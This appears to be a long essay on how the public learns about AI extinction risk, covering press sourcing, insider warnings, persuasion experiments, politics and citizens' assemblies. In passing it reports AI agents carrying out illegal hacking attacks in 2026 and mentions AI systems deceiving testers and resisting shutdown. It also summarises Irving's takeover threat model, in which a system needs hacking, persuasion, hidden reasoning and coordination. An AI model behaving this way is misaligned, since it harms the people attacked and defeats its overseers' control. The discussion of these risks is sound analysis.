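In 2025, people who came across AI in the news mostly read about a few large companies and their leaders. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Carma's analysis of 12,000 articles from that year, found that Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Jensen Huang of Nvidia 13%. Dario Amodei, who has made safety part of Anthropic's public image, received 4%.

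People in the commercial technology industry also had a disproportionate influence on *The New York Times*' AI reporting, according to a study described in Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers examined everyone the newspaper mentioned or quoted in a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024.

The choice of sources seems to affect the tone of AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US newspapers, found that they were generally cautious and wrote more about current effects than about speculative futures. They were more positive when the only people commenting on a tool were its developers or vendors. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without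 serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, said in the same article that newsrooms cover each new release but rarely check later whether the product worked.

This reliance on companies could leave the public less informed about the danger, since companies usually want to talk about their products. But it could also help inform the public, because reporters who are used to treating AI companies as the experts will pay attention when an employee says the company's work could kill everyone.

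### What can a listener learn from an insider?

An insider's warning can inform people who don't understand AI, because they don't have to follow the reasoning behind it. They only have to judge how likely the insider would be to give the warning if the danger weren't serious.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She believes that an employee like Jacob Coxon would resign and speak out with a probability of 30% if it is serious, and of 3% if it isn't. After hearing that he has resigned, she should raise her estimate to

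(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 53%

She could work this out roughly from one headline. A technical paper on how AI systems deceive their testers might justify the same change of mind, but it would take her hours to read, and she might not be able to judge it. But if she thinks the employee would have spoken out anyway, the two probabilities are equal and her estimate should stay at 10%.

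The size of the industry is one reason for her to be cautious. If a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning over a danger that isn't real, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. In that case, a single resignation should raise her estimate from 10% to no more than 15%. Warnings from several people with different jobs are stronger evidence, if they didn't simply persuade one another. Evan Hubinger, for instance, backed Coxon while staying at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI will kill all humans at roughly 50%, though he said he wasn't claiming precision (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

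Irving also gave a short version of the argument. He said that a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating with other AI agents. He thinks companies already train their systems for very similar abilities. A reader can follow this in a minute, but has to take his word for how close the systems are to having these skills.

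### Are the warnings hype?

Critics say that these warnings would be common even if the danger were small, because they serve somebody's interests. They disagree about whose.

Some people suspect the companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Bonilla accused the television networks of campaigning for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting the companies they are supposed to control. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, told OpenAI and Anthropic to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic. The column also asks why companies that are so worried don't slow down on their own.

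Others suspect campaigners. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced the money behind the open letters of 2023 in *2023*, a Techdirt essay on what she called the year of AI panic. She wrote that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, had spent half a billion dollars on work related to existential risk from AI. One of them, Open Philanthropy, provided over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction. She also wrote that many people who signed the earlier letter calling for a pause didn't believe that AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

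The research behind the warnings has weaknesses too. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that their bold claims were often unsubstantiated.

These points are good reasons for people to discount the warnings, but they don't show that the danger is small. Funding can explain why a claim spreads, but it doesn't make the claim false. Weak papers leave the size of the risk uncertain, and Bareis's review came out months before the AI agents attacked other companies in the summer of 2026.

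There is also some evidence against the idea that companies warn about AI's risks to get publicity. In 2025, Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, compared with OpenAI's 22%, and Carma concluded that Anthropic's emphasis on safety hadn't brought it much more favourable coverage than its rivals. If the warnings were a publicity strategy, it wasn't working well. Companies might still issue warnings because they hope to gain from regulation, which this evidence doesn't address.

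Competition is one possible reason a worried company doesn't stop. If it slows down alone, it may lose its place to a rival. That is a real problem, but a company with no intention of slowing down would give the same reason.

The foreign press was divided. *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's review of the coverage, quotes a writer in the London *Times* who saw naked self-interest in technology magnates' warnings. A writer in *Der Spiegel* said that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear. He changed his mind because AI agents had since carried out illegal hacking attacks and independent experts had reported on them. This evidence is a better reason to take the warnings seriously than anyone's resignation, because it doesn't depend on the motives of the person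 giving the warning.

### When the cues conflict

People who relied on well-known figures to tell them how worried to be about AI would have heard very different answers in the autumn of 2026.

| Speaker | View | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Roughly a 50% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone | He chose a career in AI safety, perhaps because he was already worried |
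| Evan Hubinger | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | The same, and he works for Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Some chance that things go wrong, but not that high | His company sells AI and could gain from some kinds of regulation |
| Donald Trump | No concerns about AI, except that the US might lose its lead over China | Safety rules could slow American companies down |

Trump's answer, which Formosa Deportiva reports, makes the insiders' warnings less useful to anyone who doesn't already distrust him. The president has access to information that the public lacks, so his calm could mean that the danger is exaggerated. But he might dismiss the warnings even if they were right, because he wants the United States to stay ahead. To decide whom to believe, a citizen has to examine Trump's motives as well as the insiders'.

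If she spends 20 minutes looking into each speaker's record and interests, the four in the table will take 80 minutes, worth about $33 at the $25 an hour used earlier. She may then find that the speakers were answering different questions. Irving's estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligent AI, while Hubinger's covers a fixed period and includes the possibility that nobody does.

People who are not looking for information about AI can easily side with whichever politician they usually trust. Their view of AI will then depend on their party. So far there is only limited evidence that this has happened, since majorities on both the left and the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

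### Why politicians may leave AI alone

Politicians could make the subject hard to miss by talking about it in speeches and advertisements. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, examined why most politicians hadn't. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, focusing on jobs and the economy rather than extinction.

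Voters seemed to want politicians to act. Among the 3,304 people who only answered the questions, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% thought politicians should intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition about it. Few of them knew much about the technology. Only 24% correctly said that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, although the question offered only three answers and respondents were paid for correct ones.

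The other participants first read a randomly chosen statement by an invented politician. In one version, the politician promised that AI would bring higher productivity and new jobs. In another, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions. The third version combined the two. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

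| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear effect |

Battiston and colleagues let people choose between an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition, and treated a shift towards the balanced one as a fall in polarisation. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic statement raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 3.9 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 6.1. The statements mostly weakened the views people already had. For example, the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic.

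Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why parties in Europe and the United States rarely mention AI in their programmes or on social media, even though nearly two-thirds of voters want politicians to intervene. A party usually looks for issues that motivate its own supporters, but talking about AI seems to move people towards the middle and make some of them less willing to act. It is also unclear who will lose from AI in the long run, so parties don't know which voters to appeal to.

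The argument is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, yet the pessimistic statement didn't clearly do so, and it increased demand for intervention more than the others did. These results give politicians little reason to avoid campaigning against AI. The invented politician also had no party or opponent, so the experiment left out the polarisation that often occurs when voters see which party takes which side. Finally, participants' stated willingness to sign a petition is weak evidence that they would do it, since about 43% of all participants said they would sign and around 3% did.

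Politicians have further reasons to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. People can see the burdens a law imposes, but not the disaster it prevents. A politician who warns of extinction also risks sounding foolish, though less so once company heads and government scientists have said the same. After Coxon's post, politicians in both US parties did call for hearings or a pause in AI research, according to Formosa Deportiva.

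### Quiet politics

People who follow a subject closely have more influence over it when politicians and most voters ignore it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter greatly to managers, but few voters follow them. Culpepper found that managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they could lobby steadily and legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. He argued that this advantage shrinks when the public starts to care, since politicians could then lose votes.

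Before September 2026, hardly any voters named AI as a top issue, and reporters relied on AI companies to explain the complicated technology. These conditions suit lobbying, because a company can argue with officials over the details of a bill without most voters hearing of it.

Campaign spending fits the theory less well. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action (not the London polling firm), which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

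An industry that could rely on quiet lobbying would have less reason to spend such sums in public. The spending suggests that companies expected a fight over AI, or wanted to warn politicians against starting one. The companies also wanted different things from one another, whereas the managers Culpepper describes mostly agreed. Quiet politics therefore explains the companies' early advantage better than the 2026 campaign.

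Voters may not have learned much about AI from the spending anyway. A committee can help a candidate who opposes regulation by paying for advertisements about crime or taxes, and people who see them will not learn why the committee paid for them. Data centres, which people could see being built, drew far more public attention.

### Asking a chatbot

Chatbots make it much easier to ask about AI risk. Someone who doesn't know what "alignment" means can ask for an explanation in plain words, then ask about anything still unclear. In Downs's terms, this lowers the cost of learning but not the cost of deciding whom to believe.

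But she still has to think of asking. The German study makes the same point about news in general. A social media feed can show people stories they didn't ask for, while a chatbot usually only answers questions. The researchers surveyed 1,461 people in the two weeks before the European elections of June 2024. About 44% had used chatbots or similar tools, but they rarely used them for political information. Those who used them this way more often tended to be more interested in politics and to trust the news more. Chatbots have spread a good deal since then, but the survey suggests that they mainly help people who were already looking.

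People may also trust a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) surveyed 900 US adults who used chatbots at least twice a week. Those who felt more emotionally attached to the chatbots trusted them more, and those with more trust used them more for information. The link between attachment and trust was stronger among people who knew less about AI. A one-time survey can't show whether attachment or trust came first, and people may well grow attached to a tool because they have found it reliable.

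A chatbot's answer could also remove the feeling of not knowing, which is one reason people look further. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. A random group also had access to AI advice. The researchers picked questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it wouldn't be sensible. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

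| Experiment | Participants | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: wrong answers written in advance | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 812 in both groups of this experiment | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 843 in both groups of this experiment | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | | 41% | 8% |
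| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 853 in both groups of this experiment | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, people with AI advice got 10% right, compared with 28% for those without it. Yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without advice. Putting money at stake made people ask for advice slightly less often and answer more accurately, but most still gave an answer when they could have declined.

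The experiments show that people with an answer in front of them seldom admit that they don't know, even when admitting it would save them money. They don't show that chatbots are usually wrong, because the researchers chose questions to produce errors, and the more advanced models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

"I don't know" is a reasonable answer to the question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Someone who gets a fluent paragraph from a chatbot may feel she has settled the matter and read no further. Or she might learn from it that experts disagree, and be better informed but no more certain. The film questions can't show which outcome is more likely, because each had a right answer.

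The fourth experiment is the most relevant to people who aren't looking, because its participants were given advice they hadn't asked for, and the advice affected them about as much as it affected people who had asked. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a person who searches for a news story may read a chatbot's answer without choosing to consult one.

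## What changes when people are given information?

In randomized experiments, people who read about an AI catastrophe usually become slightly more worried about it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The largest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, as critics of the 2023 warnings often complained. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of these experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite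 real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would be similar in tone.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. "Unclear" means that chance could explain the result.

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
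| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The first effect is equivalent to about one person in four moving up a step and nobody else moving. On a ten-step version of the same question, the effect was 0.31, which chance could explain. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and set a stricter standard than the usual 5% test, because three or four hypotheses would be expected to pass that test by chance even if none were true.

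Only one result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In May 2024, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the stricter standard. Each person rated only one immediate harm. In June, a larger sample rated every immediate harm, and the drop disappeared. The June result, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, makes a real fall of more than 0.2 points unlikely.

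This is good evidence that fear of one AI risk doesn't push out fear of another. It bears less on the critics' wider complaint, which is partly about newspapers and legislatures. People can raise their ratings of every risk on a questionnaire, but front-page space is limited, so coverage of one risk can displace coverage of another. The participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiments can't show what they thought about in the following weeks.

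Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as an example of the general rule in its title. It adds that Hoes is unlikely to have biased the study in favour of people who warn of extinction, because she announced the paper with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom".

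People don't seem to have taken the questions literally. They rated the impact of existential harms, if these happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Few people can really believe the impacts would be similar, so they probably rated extinction lower because they didn't expect it, although the question asked them to suppose that it had happened.

### How far does an argument move people?

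Headlines give hardly any reasons. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested the effect of reading an actual argument on about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again.

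In the main round, 65% gave the same answer as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. The average estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3%. This small rise is uncertain, because if people had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 17.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling, although it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument. Some people may also have answered carelessly. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

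The first round, with 40 people, had listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. The counterarguments may have been unusually effective because they came last and went unanswered. Still, people who hear about AI risk outside an experiment usually hear someone dismiss it too, so an argument that slightly raises concern on its own may have no effect there, or may even lower concern.

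The argument that experts are worried did worst, although campaigners often use it. A reader of the write-up suggested that this was because the argument mentioned that experts might put the chance of extinction at 5%. Many people had started with a higher figure, so the argument gave them a reason to lower their estimate. The messaging firm Engagious found a different problem with appeals to authority in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Its message told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

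Longer texts may work better, at least on willing readers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports a test that Scott Alexander ran on the blog's readers years before ChatGPT. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and readers of the AI essays ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo. The four AI essays had about the same effect.

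Unlike the others, Alexander's experiment included a second survey a month later, when about two-thirds of the effect remained. But only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second, and a reader wondered whether some had dropped out because they found the subject too unpleasant. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their old opinion, a little over 40% of the effect would have remained across the whole group.

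The participants were also unlike the general public. About 60% already knew the debate over AI risk fairly well, and seven in ten said they had finished their essay, which few members of the public would do unasked. Another reader suspected that participants had reported agreement out of politeness, since most could tell which view their essay was meant to promote. Alexander had asked half of them for their opinion only after reading, so that they would have no earlier answer to move away from, and both halves gave similar results. That check addresses politeness in changing an earlier answer, but not the possibility that readers agree more readily with an essay that a favourite blogger has sent them.

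### An hour at Harvard

The biggest change was found at a live event, in the study that was also the weakest experiment. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes to do the same.

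Before and after, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%, so a small shift in answers could move the median by 20 points.

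| How much people had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Their initial estimates were much like everyone else's, so their starting point doesn't explain the larger change. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

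Kestin and Soares calculate that chance is very unlikely to explain the overall rise. But nobody was randomly assigned to a different talk, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the main rival explanation, which is the effect of sitting in a room where a speaker has just said that everyone will die. The survey was anonymous, which helps a little, but the speaker also co-wrote the study.

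The audience had also chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters shown the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. If none of the others changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was about three points. The results show that people interested enough to attend can still change their minds, but not how the same event would affect people who would not have chosen to come.

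### Telling people that it will happen soon

Many warnings about AI come with a date, presumably because a near danger seems more worrying than a distant one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this idea with forecasts of job losses rather than extinction, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports their results. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast.

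Forecasts with shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about job loss than forecasts with longer ones. Reading any forecast made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but didn't change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. With about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one.

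According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the only single forecast that clearly raised worry about job loss was the most distant one, for 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found that date more believable. They ran the survey in March 2024, when most participants could look around their workplace and doubt a forecast for 2026, less than two years away.

Trippenbach and colleagues have another explanation for why near dates fail. People underestimate exponential growth, even when they are educated and know about the bias, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic and they dismiss it.

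The results suggest that warning of extinction "by the end of the decade" instead of "one day" may add little, and could even make the claim easier to reject. This is a guess, because the study was about jobs, and people may rely more on who is making the forecast when the subject is extinction.

### Which danger to mention first

If information about extinction moves people so little, campaigners may do better with other topics. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

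This method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. One of the 18 themes would come last whether all of them persuaded people or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the test as measuring what would drive people to act, but nobody in it signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could greatly affect a theme's score. The mental health theme would have scored about average without one message that did very badly, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made him doubt what was real. Differently worded warnings about extinction might also have done better, though probably not as well as the messages about jobs.

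*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes a trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index in which environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

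Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs came first in the United States and well below the environment in Britain. The American focus groups suggest caution about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

The founder sees the same pattern in behaviour. PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. It would be fairer to compare the protest with the meetings about data centres, some of which had to move outdoors to fit everyone in.

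Stories about a particular person also seem to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those told through statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Warnings about extinction can't easily focus on one victim, because all 8 billion people would be victims.

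All this supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to lead with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger risk. This approach would probably bring in more supporters. But a campaign can succeed this way without telling anyone about the larger risk, and then its supporters have no reason to care about that part of the law. A town angry about a data centre's noise may be satisfied when the company builds it somewhere else, and parents may be satisfied with age checks on chatbots, but neither change makes a company less likely to lose control of its most capable system.

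The founder expects people to learn as they go, so that a parent who starts by worrying about AI companions comes to see why these systems are hard to make safe at all. The founder's example is Britain's Online Safety Act. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to harmful posts on Instagram, and the law that followed covers far more than those posts, but it still deals with what platforms show their users. Loss of control is a different kind of problem, and the founder concedes that the overlap between the two sets of rules is the post's least proven claim.

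One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about AI's immediate harms, so the study could test the hope that learning about these harms also makes people more worried about extinction. If it does, campaigners could teach people about extinction risk by talking about jobs and bias, but otherwise they would have to explain that risk separately.

Campaigners who want particular laws may not need to explain the risk of catastrophe. Engagious found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger controls on exports of AI chips. Support like this is easy to win in a survey that mentions no costs, and people who don't know what the kill switch is for may quickly stop supporting it once a company says the switch will raise prices.

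Talking about extinction may also work better with some audiences than others. The founder of the campaign group ControlAI says a three-person team there used this approach to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. Members of parliament have much more reason than voters to sit through the argument, because it is their job to listen and they can act on what they learn.

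Both message tests also took place before September 2026, when millions of people heard the warning from company employees. Extinction may have come last in 2025 partly because it sounded like a film plot. Repeating the American test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction still comes last.

### More worried or better informed?

People can become more worried about AI without learning anything, for example because they trust the speaker, want to please the researcher or are reacting to a frightening headline. They can also learn a lot and become less worried, if they hadn't heard the best objections to these concerns before. The experiments above measured worry, estimates of risk and support for policies. A higher estimate of extinction risk doesn't count as knowledge, because nobody knows the right answer.

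At Harvard, people raised their estimates and became more confident in them. Confidence rose most among those who had previously heard only a little about the topic. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but it could also be because people had heard one good speaker and had not yet heard a better one argue the other side.

A test of knowledge could ask participants to explain in their own words why an AI system might resist being switched off, and to give the strongest reply to that argument. AI Impacts only asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, and self-reports of understanding are unreliable.

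It would be just as useful to know whether information makes people look for more. Researchers could end a survey with a link to a neutral summary, count how many people in each group open it, and ask everyone a month later what they have read since. If one headline led even a few per cent of people to read for an hour, it would add more to public knowledge than its effect on the average rating suggests, though it might add less if people felt they had heard enough.

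### Paying a hundred people to learn

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to inform participants as well as collect their opinions. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the subject over several days and make recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material and time for discussion, and then survey them again. Organisers usually pay people to take part.

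This changes both sides of the calculation that makes it rational for a voter to stay ignorant. Suppose an assembly of 101 members chooses between two AI policies, one of which would lower everyone's risk of death by one percentage point. If every split of the other 100 votes is equally likely, a member has about a 1 in 100 chance of casting the deciding vote. With the earlier figures for a self-interested voter, learning is worth

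1/100 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $100

This return of $100 equals four hours of her time at $25 an hour. Her return from voting in a presidential election is a sixtieth of a cent. But governments often ignore assemblies. If there were only a one in ten chance that the government would follow this one's recommendations, the return would fall to $10, or 24 minutes of her time.

The payment of $25 an hour then makes up for whatever else someone gives up by attending, which leaves only the effort of listening. She could still daydream and collect the money, but having to discuss the subject with the people at her table, who expect her to have something to say, probably stops her. Other people's expectations were among the strongest predictors of information seeking in the research on other risks, and an assembly is designed to create them.

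Assemblies can influence political decisions. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year. That was a question of values, on which a citizen's judgment is as good as anyone's. How likely AI is to escape human control is partly a technical question, which citizens can't settle after a week of briefings. They are better able to decide how much risk the public should accept, or who should have to prove that a system is safe.

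The largest early deliberative poll on AI was about chatbots. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held it in October 2023 with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed topics such as how human a chatbot should seem and what it should remember about its users. More of them thought AI had a positive impact after the discussions than before.

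The Harvard audience, by contrast, became more alarmed after a talk about extinction. This could happen without either group being misled, because a day spent on chatbots teaches people what chatbots are good for, while an hour spent on extinction teaches them why it might happen. The people who choose the question and write the briefing therefore strongly influence the result, and in the first case they included a company that makes chatbots. A fairer test of what informed citizens think would be a deliberative poll on loss of control, with a briefing approved by both critics and believers and a control group that only answers the surveys.

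Even a perfect citizens' assembly would directly inform only its members. Everyone else would hear about it, if at all, as another news story. But its conclusions could give them a better cue than most of those they have now, because the members would have no shares in an AI company, no research budget and no election to win. A voter who doesn't know whether to believe Amodei or Trump might reasonably ask what a hundred people like her decided after hearing both sides.

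## How long does public attention to a remote catastrophe last?

A surge of public interest in a danger usually fades within months or a few years, even if the danger remains. Anthony Downs, the economist behind the theory of rational ignorance, described this pattern when Americans had suddenly become interested in pollution and he wondered how long it would last. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

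1. Before the public notices. Some experts or campaigners are alarmed, but few other people are. Conditions are often worse at this stage than later.
2. Alarmed discovery. A dramatic event makes people aware of the problem. They are frightened, but also confident that the country can soon solve it.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would require a lot of money and some sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem, as drivers do from the cars that produce smog.
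4. Decline. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the subject out of their minds, and others get bored. Meanwhile, another issue reaches the second stage.
5. After the peak. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes set up during the surge usually survive, and average attention stays higher than in the first stage.

Downs expected this to happen to problems that meet three conditions to some degree. Most people don't suffer from the problem (usually fewer than 15% do), its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting, or no longer is. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces much of the paper, points out that in Gallup's surveys the economy is a constant concern while other issues come and go. This fits Downs's account, since a bad economy hurts almost everyone and so doesn't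 meet the first condition.

The risk of an AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. Nobody has suffered one yet, many people find AI useful or own shares in the companies that make it, and news such as a researcher's resignation becomes less exciting with repetition. The second stage fits less well, because the alarm of September 2026 came with little confidence that anyone could solve the problem. People who never expected a quick solution can't be disappointed to learn that solving the problem is expensive, but they may be discouraged from the start.

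### Does attention stay higher afterwards?

Downs based his theory on his impressions and left others to test it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Most policy areas had one clearly busiest decade, usually during or just after a peak in public concern. They also reported that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the busiest decade than before it.

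That figure is less convincing because the periods before and after the peak differ in length. The table converts the counts into changes per year for the areas that were busiest in the 1940s or 1960s.

| Policy area | Busiest decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
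| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Government activity was higher afterwards in three areas and lower in two. These counts don't measure public attention, and the Cold War probably explains much of the increase in defence.

Green-Pedersen and Wolfe (2010), in *The Institutionalization of Attention in the US and Denmark*, measured politicians' attention to the environment from 1961 to 2005 by its share of congressional hearings in the United States and of parliamentary debate in Denmark. The American share surged in the early 1970s and then stayed above its 1960s level. It surged again between 1988 and 1992, when Congress held 706 hearings on the environment, but returned to its 1970s level in the 1990s. Denmark had one large surge, from 1985 to 1988, and its share stayed higher afterwards.

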